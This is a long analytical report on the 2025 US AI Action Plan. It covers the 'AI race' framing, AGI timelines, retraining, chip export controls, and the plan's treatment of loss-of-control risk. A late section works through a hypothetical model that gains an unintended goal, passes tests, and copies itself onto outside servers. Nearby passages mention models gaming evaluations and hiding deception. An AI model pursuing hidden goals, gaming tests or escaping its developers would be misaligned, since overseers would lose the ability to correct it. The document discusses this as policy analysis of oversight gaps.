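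The White House did not define "ecosystem". The introduction mentions chips, models and applications, so the word probably covers the whole technology stack and the people who use it. The plan also proposes ways to track the competition. CAISI would compare American and adversary systems and follow the adoption of foreign AI, and defense and intelligence officials would compare how widely each country's security agencies use AI tools. None of these proposals sets a score that would count as winning.

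Sacks did offer a way to measure who wins. According to CIO Dive, he said at the June conference that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", but if the Chinese technology company Huawei had 80% of the market, "that means we lost". Shortly before the plan came out, he repeated the test using American companies' share of the AI market, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

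Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". He suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that these would be hard to count for Chinese systems.

Under Sacks's market-share test, an American share of 50% would be neither a win nor a loss. The result also depends on which product officials count, since a Chinese model running on American chips raises the American share of compute and lowers the American share of models. Sacks didn't always judge the race by market share. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard, he warned that the United States could lose, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

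### Is there a finish line?

The White House called the plan a "roadmap to victory" but never said what victory would be. The plan is also inconsistent about whether the United States is already dominant. In the first sentence, the country is racing to "achieve" dominance, but a few lines later it must "retain" dominance.

The comparison with the space race does not supply a finish line either. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person in orbit, but Americans could still say they had won because they met President John F. Kennedy's specific goal of a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such endpoint. The Moon landing also gave the United States no control over the Soviet Union, which kept its missiles and its space program. The landing is therefore a poor example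 if the White House meant that arriving first would settle who holds power in the world.

The most extreme wording is in the plan's epigraph, where Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It comes from a January 23, 2025 order that set up a council of science advisers. That order, Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), covers AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology. The White House replaced the last two with an ellipsis but left "these fields" in the next sentence. The epigraph is therefore weak evidence that Trump expected AI alone to decide the balance of power.

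Taken literally, "unchallenged" would mean that no other country was close. Sacks did not think this was true in June 2025, when he estimated that China was "maybe" three to six months behind.

### Two kinds of race

The term "AI race" can mean either of two contests. In a *breakthrough race*, the first country to build AI with some decisive ability wins for good. In an *adoption race*, the winner is the country whose chips, models and standards most of the world uses over many years.

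*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on racing to superintelligence, illustrates the assumption behind a breakthrough race by quoting Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The paper contrasts this with the Industrial Revolution. If AI spreads through economies as gradually as industrial technology did, other states can probably keep up militarily, and the leader gains no decisive advantage.

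*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) expresses the difference as a single variable, the winner's advantage *W*. It runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A breakthrough race has a *W* close to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead of China, the upper end of Sacks's estimate.

In a breakthrough race, American developers might build a decisive system in January 2030 and Chinese developers an equivalent one in July. If the United States needs four months to turn its system into a permanent advantage, it wins by May. If it needs nine months, China has its own system before the United States finishes, and the American lead may be worth almost nothing.

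**Adoption race.** The same number of new customers choose an AI supplier every month for ten years, and they never switch. American companies win 80% of them while they are ahead and 50% once China has caught up. If China catches up after six months, the American share at the end is:

(6 × 80% + 114 × 50%) ÷ 120 = 51.5%

Being ahead for six months added only 1.5 percentage points. If American companies had won 60% of customers in the remaining 114 months, perhaps through lower prices, they would have finished with 61%. The lead would matter much more if it lasted, since a country that stayed six months ahead for the whole decade would finish with 80% of customers.

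The adoption example assumes that early customers do not attract later ones. An Atlantic Council researcher quoted by Brookie, Herr and colleagues argues that they might, because better models bring in more users, whose data helps improve the models. Arbel and Tokson see few such effects in AI and expect customers to switch according to price and convenience. If the researcher is right, a short early lead could grow into a large one even without a decisive breakthrough.

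### Which race fits the plan better?

The table sorts the main passages from the White House text.

| Passage in the plan | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The "largest AI ecosystem" brings the benefits | Adoption | Size matters, not who arrives first |
| Slow adoption by large organizations is a bottleneck | Adoption | Better models alone will not win |
| Open models could become "global standards" | Adoption | The benefit comes from wide use |
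| The United States should build an "enduring global alliance" | Adoption | The contest lasts for years |
| America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" | Either | Better systems help in both races |
| Adversaries should not get advanced compute | Either | This slows their research and their exports |
| America must remain the "leading pioneer" of AI breakthroughs | Breakthrough, weakly | Being first matters, but no breakthrough ends the race |
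| Agencies should gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Breakthrough, weakly | A surprise matters most if it could be decisive |

Most of the plan fits an adoption race. Perhaps the best evidence is the passage on testing, where the White House wrote that the risks in American frontier models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". Officials would have less reason to prepare for rivals catching up if they expected whichever country came first to win permanently.

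The passages on military power could describe a race to a breakthrough, but they also fit gradual change. The White House expected AI to enable "novel military capabilities", and Sacks warned that losing would change the balance of power "in a very unfavorable way". Steel and oil also changed the balance of power, though no single moment decided the outcome. The introduction promises "an industrial revolution", which *The Manhattan Trap* uses as its example of gradual change.

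This was a shift from the previous administration. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key Biden officials grew more concerned about AGI and came to base policy on the idea that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so they concentrated on restricting China's access to chips. Under Trump, Sacks described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

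### Exporting to allies while denying adversaries

In an adoption race, the United States benefits from selling as much AI technology as possible. Yet the White House also wanted to keep advanced chips away from adversaries, and each chip sold abroad is one that could end up in the wrong place. The plan's main proposals cover both aims:

- **Full-stack export packages.** Groups of companies propose packages, the Commerce Department chooses among them, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank help to arrange the sales. The export order Trump signed the same day requires each group to name its target countries, explain who will own and run the data centers, and comply with export controls, according to the Federal Register.
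- **Chip location verification.** Officials would explore using features of advanced chips to confirm that they are not in "countries of concern". One possible method is to time a chip's reply to a server in a known place. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away.
- **Controls on chipmaking sub-systems.** The United States and its allies already restrict major chipmaking systems but not many of the components inside them. A country that cannot buy a complete machine may therefore be able to buy parts and build its own. The White House recommended new controls on these parts.
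- **Pressure on allies.** Allies should adopt American controls and not "backfill", which means selling adversaries what American companies no longer can. If they do, the United States should consider tariffs or its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

These proposals are compatible in principle, since governments often sell weapons to allies and refuse to sell them to enemies. But in practice, a buyer has to accept American rules about whom it may trade with along with American products. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, in the reactions collected by Brookie and colleagues, called full-stack exports the carrot and the broad export control system a "rather large stick". Cameron Kerry, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), warned that an all-or-nothing package would make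 countries more worried about depending on American technology. Many countries want to keep some control over their AI systems, so they may prefer to buy only chips or only cloud services.

The administration had just repealed one way of managing the conflict, Biden's "diffusion" rule, which would have limited chip exports to many countries, including friendly ones, partly to prevent chips from reaching China. Sacks objected that "diffusion is how technology companies win". In India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, another signatory of the plan, complained that the rule had put partners like India in a "supposed second tier" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The repeal made exports easier but made preventing diversion depend more on tools such as location checks, which show where a chip is but not who is using it over the internet.

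The conflict is sharpest over sales to China itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in September 2025 that selling chips to China was self-defeating, since even older ones could improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales took revenue from Huawei and slowed its progress. His argument makes sense in an adoption race, where Huawei competes for customers, but in a breakthrough race it would be reckless to supply a rival with computing power for the sake of market share. The plan supports denying compute to adversaries. Sacks, however, wanted both a large American market share and "a large compute differential" with China, and these goals can require different decisions about the same shipment.

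The government was still pursuing both aims in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported a new rule tightening chip controls. Three days later, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had chosen 33 groups for the export program and promised them priority in export reviews.

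The program had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But high demand does not show that the program increases exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the program to approve deals that companies would make anyway.

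### Criticism of the race language

Academic criticism of the race framing predates the plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) examined the risks of race rhetoric and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

A common complaint about the plan is that nobody can tell when the race is over. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council asked what the United States was racing toward, and compared the situation to Britain and Germany building ever larger battleships before the First World War. Without a destination, he wrote, it is hard to know whether winning is "worth what we lose to get there". The best reply is that competition can be real without an end. Car companies compete for customers every year, and a country can sensibly want its companies to do well. This reply defends much of the plan's content, but not its use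 of words like "victory".

Other critics doubt that a lead can last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that speeding up may help competitors speed up too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that current security cannot stop states from stealing models, and that a country falling behind might turn to sabotage or military attack.

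Arbel and Tokson also discuss the best counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical knowledge that is hard to copy. AI that improves itself could also widen a lead, though they expect diminishing returns and hardware shortages to slow its improvement. These manufacturing examples support the plan's proposals on chips and energy, but they are a much weaker argument for removing rules on AI models, which spread more easily.

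A third group of critics argues that China is not in the race that Americans describe. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI strategy, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race narrative largely "a fiction", since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. But public documents are limited evidence of a secretive government's plans, and several Chinese company heads have said they want to build AGI. The criticism also applies mainly to a breakthrough race. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes China supporting companies across the full stack with capital and subsidized compute, as a country in an adoption race would.

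Race language may also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel forced to race if the narrative takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that essays from a Cambridge University project make a similar point. Some anecdotal evidence comes from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Defenders can answer that the rivalry predates the plan, since China set a goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The language also did not rule out diplomacy, as the US and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI by May 2026.

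The most practical criticism is that people use the race to avoid discussing whether a particular rule is worthwhile. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms-race frame as a political tool that limits regulation at home and weakens agreements abroad. For example, opponents of a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Some were investors with money at stake, but a rule's effect on competitiveness is still a legitimate concern.

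How much a delay for safety testing matters depends on the kind of race. If a few months could decide everything, even a short delay might be unacceptable, though an accident with such a powerful system would also be far worse. In an adoption race, companies would lose some sales during a three-month delay, but might win them back with reliable products. The White House mostly described an adoption race, so its account only modestly supports the argument that there is no time for safety rules.

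## What does the plan say about when more powerful AI will arrive?

The Action Plan contains no forecast of AGI and mentions no year after 2025. It does contain several remarks about how AI might develop, and some of its recommendations make much more sense if AGI is close.

### What a word search finds

The counts below cover the White House's full PDF, from the cover to page 23, including the epigraph, contents list and footnotes. Shorter copies give different counts. For example, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, starts at the first pillar and omits eight of the nine uses of "race".

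| Term | Count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | – |
| Artificial general intelligence | 0 | – |
| Superintelligence | 0 | – |
| Dominance | 8 | Six about AI or technology, two in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council |
| Race | 9 | Eight on the cover, in the epigraph or in the introduction, one in a passage on the power grid |
| Frontier | 15 | Ten about AI models, projects or developers, two in the contents list, three other uses |

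Most of the plan's race language comes before the recommendations. After they begin, the word "race" appears only once, on page 16, where the White House wrote that a larger grid would help in "winning the AI race".

The plan leaves out the idea of AGI as well as the word. The closest it comes is on page 8, where it says "increasingly powerful general-purpose models" show promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. That describes a capable research assistant, well short of AGI. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, said in a June 2026 podcast interview (Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that the plan should probably have been more explicit about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff".

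### The plan's statements about time

The White House described the plan as a set of goals "for near-term execution" that "this Administration can deliver". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so officials had about three and a half years to carry it out. That time limit doesn't show how fast they expected AI to improve.

The passages that do concern the future of AI are spread across the three pillars.

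| Page | Statement | What the White House recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bureaucracy should not smother AI "at this early stage" | Find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI |
| 8 | "Nascent capabilities" promise to speed up science | Invest in automated laboratories |
| 9 | "Future breakthroughs" may transform what AI can do | Fund research into new paradigms |
| 16 | AI could have "vastly expanded capabilities" in the future | Write standards for high-security data centers |
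| 18 | AI will become more useful for cyberattack and defense as its coding improves | Set up a center for sharing information on threats |
| 22 | The most powerful systems may pose new security risks "in the near future" | Have CAISI test frontier models together with their developers |

The plan comes closest to a forecast on page 22, where it warns of dangers in the near future, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But a model could help someone attack a power company while being much worse than people at most other work, so an official could accept the warning and still not expect AGI until 2050. The plan also recommends tests but doesn't specify what CAISI or the developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

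The phrase "early stage" is harder to interpret. It might mean that AI will become far more powerful, or only that most businesses have barely started using it. Either way, it suggests that stricter rules could be appropriate later, but the White House did not say how officials would know when that point had come.

The passage on paradigms describes large language models as one "paradigm shift" and allows for others. Some researchers would expect AGI later if it needs a new paradigm, while others would worry that a breakthrough could bring it suddenly. The recommendation only makes research into new paradigms a funding priority, so it doesn't commit the government to either view.

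### Is slow adoption the bottleneck?

The White House wrote that "limited and slow adoption", especially by large, established organizations, is holding back AI's full potential, and that the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models and tools (p. 5). The causes it listed include distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. The plan mostly treats rules as obstacles, but the last cause implies that some standards would help AI spread.

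The claim is plausible for the AI tools of 2025. A hospital that buys a better model still has to connect it to patient records, train its nurses and settle who is liable for mistakes. Improving the model further would do little to shorten that work. Ball wanted to include case studies of such barriers, in hospital record-keeping and at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but ran out of time.

The passage begins with the word "today", so it does not predict that future systems will also spread slowly. An AI that could learn a hospital's software by itself, as a new employee does, would take less work to adopt. Distrust and questions of liability would remain, but AGI could still spread faster than earlier tools.

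Slow adoption also offers little protection against the security risks on page 22, since a criminal can use a model to attack a hospital that has never adopted AI. The danger of cyberattacks or loss of control can begin as soon as a powerful system exists, whereas economic growth may depend more on when most organizations start using the system than on when a company builds it.

### Will AI complement workers or replace them?

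In the plan's introduction, the White House promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but later in the plan it recommended paying for the rapid retraining of people affected by "AI-related job displacement".

The two passages are compatible if the promise is about workers as a group, because some people could lose their jobs to AI while most others become more productive. But the promise has no conditions, and the recommendations treat the outcome as uncertain. The White House proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". Officials would have little reason to plan for a range if they were sure that AI would only complement workers. The plan doesn't define the upper end, so the hub could study only modest changes in office work or also AI that can do nearly all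 of it.

Deputy Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling was more open about the uncertainty in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. He wrote that nobody could be sure how AI's capabilities would evolve, and that the speed of change would probably be a greater challenge than job loss. He also announced that the hub would launch in January, but in June 2026 the department was still preparing to launch it "in the coming months", according to CDO Magazine (2026).

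A bipartisan Senate bill would require the department to set up the hub. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that most witnesses at a July hearing on the bill expected AI to change the tasks people do at work more than it would cause mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, said early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. She still wanted measurement systems that would be "resilient across several possible futures", which is similar to the plan's idea of scenario planning.

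The department had made more progress on retraining. In June, the Department of Labor's *Training and Employment Guidance Letter No. 15-25* (2026) offered about $50 million in grants under the plan, aiming to place people in paid work or paid training within six months of enrollment. Such grants have usually followed a local event like a mass layoff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026). This time, the department treated AI's transformation of the economy as such an event, and expected it to continue "at an increasing pace". That is a firmer statement about speed than any in the Action Plan, though it also gives no date.

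### The emergency compute clause

On page 12, the plan recommends that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies and other operators that would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated purpose is to let the military make full use of AI and computing "during a significant conflict".

Ball drew attention to the clause in the Cognitive Revolution interview, saying the plan "obliquely references" the military commandeering all the country's data centers in a crisis and linking them for a purpose he left open. He compared the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing about superintelligence. Ball thought few people had noticed the clause because of its "sufficiently mundane language".

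The clause is milder than his summary. Priority access means the military's work runs first, which might take only a small share of a company's chips. The text does not refer to all data centers or to joining them together, and the companies would have agreed to the terms in advance. Still, Ball's remark suggests that at least one drafter was thinking about an emergency in which a single project might need an enormous amount of compute. An ordinary war would also increase demand, for example to analyze satellite images, but it is hard to see why it would require every data center in the country. Given Ball's explanation, the clause is probably the plan's clearest hint of AGI, though a reader who had not seen his explanation could reasonably take the clause for routine military planning.

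The government may already have much of this power. As Ball explained, the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's if he determines that AI hardware is scarce and essential to national security, though the government would have to pay the market rate. Agreements could still save time by settling prices and technical arrangements before an emergency.

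### Testing the policies against three arrival dates

Strategies that take a long time to pay off are most valuable if AGI is far away, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out. Another Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, argues that people should spread their estimates over a wide range of years because well-informed experts still disagree. A government that took this advice would check how each policy performs across that range.

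The table below assesses six of the plan's measures in three cases. In the first, AGI arrives three years after the plan, in July 2028, while Trump is still in office. In the second, it arrives after 15 years, in July 2040. In the third, it never arrives, although AI keeps getting better at particular tasks. A measure is robust if it seems worthwhile in all three cases, and a bet if its value depends heavily on when AGI arrives.

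| Measure | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2040 | No AGI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Only quick projects finish in time | Most projects finish in time | Useful for ordinary AI and other industries | Mostly robust |
| Chip controls | Very valuable | Rivals may make their own chips | Some military value, but lost sales mount | Bet on an early date |
| Emergency military compute | Possibly critical | Useful if kept up to date | Useful in a major war | Robust |
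| Retraining | Probably far too small | Time to adapt and expand | Useful for ordinary job losses | Bet on gradual change |
| Interpretability research | May come too late | Good chance of paying off | Makes AI more reliable | Robust, if fast enough |
| Light regulation | Little time to add rules | Time to learn first | Lower costs for companies | Bet on a late date |

Whether new permits help in time depends on what companies want to build. Suppa data center takes two years from permit to operation, a major power line takes ten, and agencies approve both in July 2026. In the first case, the data center would open just as AGI arrives, and the power line would open eight years later. The plan's stopgaps, such as keeping old power plants running and using backup generators, would matter more in that case. In the other two cases, the line would be useful, and other industries could use it even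 if demand for AI were lower than expected.

Faster permits could also bring AGI sooner by making more compute available. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 and doubted that developers could control it might oppose the measure. Faster permitting makes sense as an infrastructure investment whenever AGI arrives, but its value as a safety policy may depend on the date.

Denying a rival finished chips can limit its AI training within months. The proposed controls on parts for chipmaking machines would do little by 2028 and more in the early 2030s, because factories that already have their machines can keep producing chips. An early arrival of more powerful AI would therefore strengthen the case for denying finished chips more than the case for controlling parts.

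The compute agreements are a less burdensome precaution. Officials could negotiate them fairly quickly, and the main harm would come only if the military used them and pushed hospitals, banks and other customers off the same machines. If AGI were 15 years away, the Defense Department would have to renew the agreements as companies and data centers changed.

Roodman and Massenkoff write in *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* that retraining is the most popular policy for dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Work Shift, a publication on jobs and education, reports that many experts doubt it would be enough, often pointing to the lackluster results of American programs. Scale is another problem. At an assumed $10,000 per person, the Labor Department's $50 million would retrain 5,000 people in a labor force of more than 160 million. That could help after several factory closures,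 but it would make little difference if AI took over most office work by 2028.

The choice of target jobs is more robust. The department wants to move people into manufacturing, aerospace, energy and construction, where much of the work is physical, so AGI might not replace electricians at the same time as accountants. But that advantage could be short-lived. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that recent progress had cut his timeline for robots that can handle objects skillfully to "about eight months".

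Supporters of early action argue that the government should help workers without waiting for better forecasts. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, calls uncertainty about the pace of job loss "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. A writer quoted by Work Shift adds that if the shock proves limited, the country will have "spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway". This is a good reason to improve the training system, but it does not show that retraining could handle a sudden, very large shock.

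The research hub would be useful whenever AGI arrives, because someone has to notice which scenario is happening. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) argues that governments built their statistical systems for slower-moving economies and cannot yet track AI's effects quickly enough. But a delay in launching the hub matters more if AGI arrives soon. By June 2026, the department had gone 11 months without launching it. That is 31% of the time between the plan's release and AGI if AGI arrives in July 2028, but only 6% if it arrives in July 2040.

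Interpretability research would also be worthwhile in all three cases. The White House justified it by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake, which is also true of AI well short of AGI. When AGI arrives mainly affects how urgently the government should pursue the research. A breakthrough in 2035 would help if AGI arrived in 2040, but would be too late if it arrived in 2028. The plan sets no budget or deadline for this work.

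Of the plan's policies, light regulation depends most on AGI arriving late. Suppose officials realized in July 2027 that AGI was a year away, and needed 18 months to write and adopt a safety rule. The rule would take effect in January 2029, six months after AGI arrived. The plan only targets rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI, so agencies could keep those they consider necessary. But the federal government already had few binding rules for frontier models, so the greater risk is that it will write new ones too late.

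These measures do not imply a single timeline. Denying chips to rivals would benefit the government most if AGI were close, while light regulation and modest retraining would suit a world where AGI was distant or never came. The only numerical schedule among the plan's recommendations is for CAISI to hold meetings about how to evaluate AI "at least twice per year". A defender could call this mix of measures a sensible hedge by officials who did not know when AGI would arrive, but a hedge works better if they have decided in advance what evidence would make them change course. CAISI's tests and the hub's scenarios could supply such evidence, but the plan does not link any result to stricter rules, a larger retraining program or looser chip controls.

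## How does the plan deal with the risk of losing control of AI?

The Action Plan has no section on losing control of AI. It recommends research on "AI control systems", tests of the most capable models and preparations for AI failures, which could all help if an AI system acted against its operators' wishes. But the White House justified them mainly by citing other dangers, such as military systems that behave unpredictably and people who use AI to make weapons.

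The table covers the six relevant passages. The first five come from the text in AGORA. The last is from the introduction, which the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025).

| Passage | Danger | Reason offered | Who is responsible | What AI developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness research | Unpredictable behavior | Use of AI in defense and wherever lives are at stake | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Nothing |
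| Evaluations ecosystem | Unreliable performance | Better measurement in regulated industries | Mainly NIST, CAISI's parent agency | Nothing for now |
| Tests of frontier models | Cyberattacks, weapons, new security vulnerabilities | National defense and homeland security | CAISI | Nothing, unless they agree to take part |
| Incident response | AI system failures | Keeping critical services running | Mainly NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Nothing |
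| Biosecurity | Malicious actors who make pathogens | Safe use of AI in biology | OSTP, for data sharing | Nothing |
| Pledge in the introduction | "Emerging and unforeseen risks" | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### Control research as a way to use AI more

The White House wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to lead a program on interpretability, control, and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.

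The argument for the program is that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and in other work "where lives are at stake". Breakthroughs on these problems would therefore let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* summarizes the argument similarly.

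Someone worried about loss of control could accept the first two steps but conclude instead that perhaps people should limit what they let a model do until the research succeeds. Nobody can rule out that an unpredictable model will resist correction. The White House treated unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI and did not discuss it as a danger of building more powerful systems.

The motive may not matter much for the research itself, since a tool that reveals why a model mistakes a truck for a tank might also reveal that a model is hiding something from its operators. But the motive can affect which systems researchers study. The military cares about systems that soldiers and analysts will use, while an AI company could lose control of a model during training or internal testing, before the model has any customers.

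The motive also affects what officials do when control research succeeds. If the research makes AI reliable enough for a task, the plan's logic is to hand the task over to AI. The plan recommends that once the Defense Department has automated a workflow, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. Staff who no longer do a job can forget how to do it, so this recommendation could make it harder for people to take back control later.

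### Tests of what models can do

The White House wanted CAISI to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but companies can decline without breaking any rule.

These tests are indirectly useful against loss of control. A model would probably need hacking skills to escape from its developer's servers, so a high score on a cyber test is a warning. But the test measures only whether a model can hack when asked, not whether it would do so unasked, and a model that hacks very well may still follow its instructions.

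The plan comes closest to describing hostile AI when it recommends that CAISI check adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". The White House was presumably thinking of behavior that a foreign government or company had planted. Testers could use some of the same methods to find bad behavior that nobody intended, but the recommendation does not cover American models.

The plan's section on an "AI evaluations ecosystem" is more about quality than danger. NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes, and the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would pay for testbeds in fields such as farming and health care. The section also says that, over time, "regulators should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI, which might eventually create duties for companies. A health regulator could ask for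 test results before a hospital buys a diagnostic tool. Such rules would probably not apply to a general-purpose model that a company uses only on its own servers.

### Failures, pathogens and unforeseen risks

The White House wanted the country to prepare so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". NIST would work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" that teams can carry to an emergency. CISA would add AI to its playbooks for cyber incidents, and require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs and CAISI where appropriate. Other agencies would encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities, but nobody would have to report an incident.

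Adding AI to cybersecurity playbooks could help in a loss-of-control incident, even though the White House wrote only about failures and vulnerabilities. Loss of control is a harder problem than a system failure. If the software that balances a power grid breaks down, engineers can disconnect it and switch to a backup without expecting it to interfere. An AI system that copied itself to other computers would be more like an intruder, and cybersecurity teams already have experience with opponents who hide and spread.

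The White House also wrote that AI in safety-critical uses should be "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and should raise an alert about attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. A utility with such monitoring might notice early that its AI was behaving strangely. The passage covers AI in use at places like power plants and hospitals, but not models still inside an AI company.

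The biosecurity section is stricter. The White House wanted the government to enforce the requirement that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also asked OSTP to help suppliers share data about suspicious customers. The stated danger is a malicious person, but a supplier that properly verifies its customers would also make it harder for an AI agent to buy dangerous DNA under a false name. Screening is therefore one of the few measures in the plan that could restrain an AI system acting on its own.

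The pledge to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks" is broad enough to include loss of control. But it appears in the same sentence as theft and misuse, and the White House added only that the task would require "constant vigilance", without saying who should watch, what they should look for or whom they should tell. Four months later, CNAS (2025) still listed the ability to detect and analyze emerging AI risks among the capacities the federal government needed to build.

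### A loss-of-control case, step by step

Suppose an AI company trains a model to do its programming, and the model picks up a goal that the developers did not intend.

1. The model learns the goal during training. Interpretability research might one day let developers notice this, but the plan does not require them to look.
2. The model behaves well in tests. If the company agrees, CAISI can examine the model and may find that it is very good at hacking. The finding has no automatic consequence, because the plan sets no capability threshold above which a company must add safeguards or delay a release.
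3. The company runs thousands of copies on its own servers. It does not have to inform anyone. Under Biden's 2023 order, which named evasion of human control as a risk, officials would at least have known about a large enough training run.
4. Some copies spread to outside computers. Well-prepared response teams could help find and remove them, and infrastructure operators could warn each other through the information-sharing center that the plan proposes. Both would start late if the company kept quiet.
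5. The company believes it has fixed the problem and keeps the model running. The plan gives no official the authority to halt the model's use or further development.

The measures would help most with understanding a model and responding to an incident. They would help less with detecting the risk of losing control, since the main tests cover other dangers and require the company's consent.

The White House could have used the plan to recommend the missing powers, including those that would need an act of Congress. It could also have proposed a new version of Biden's reporting requirement, which relied on an existing law.

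### What the government had carried out by late 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the whole plan. By August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the remaining 33 could not be verified from public information.

#### The DARPA program

The control research became a program called AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and in close collaboration with CAISI. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies met to agree on research problems. The meeting led to a roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), with 15 challenges for university researchers, five for each of the three problems in the Action Plan. DARPA published it on June 1, 2026, ten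 months after the plan, and promised to update it every six months.

The roadmap discusses loss of control far more directly than the plan does. It attributes many AI failures to training goals that do not capture what people want, or to skills that work in training but fail badly in new situations. It calls for secure sandboxes that limit what an AI agent can do and what data it can reach, since the agent "may not be inherently trustworthy", perhaps because its learned goals differ from its operator's. One example is an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior". The roadmap also asks for methods that "probe for deception and goal drift" in capable agents that can recognize a test and game it. The control research as a whole is meant to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

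The stated purpose is still defense. DARPA wants American AI dominance to rest on systems "as secure and reliable as they are capable", and argues that companies neglect security and reliability problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. It also accepts some risks for military reasons. For example, according to the roadmap, the benefits of AI that keeps learning during a mission outweigh the dangers, so researchers should make such systems secure.

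The program is still at an early stage. Program manager Matthew Marge wrote in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) that projects would receive $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. DARPA reported nearly 130 responses to a call for universities to describe their capabilities. A forum of companies, universities and officials is to choose and fund the projects. DARPA announced in June that the forum would launch that summer, but in October its program page still described the forum as something AI Forge "will establish". The page may have been out of date, but no research results from the program appear to be public yet.

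#### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

CAISI succeeded the AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce announced the change on June 3, 2025, seven weeks before the plan, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

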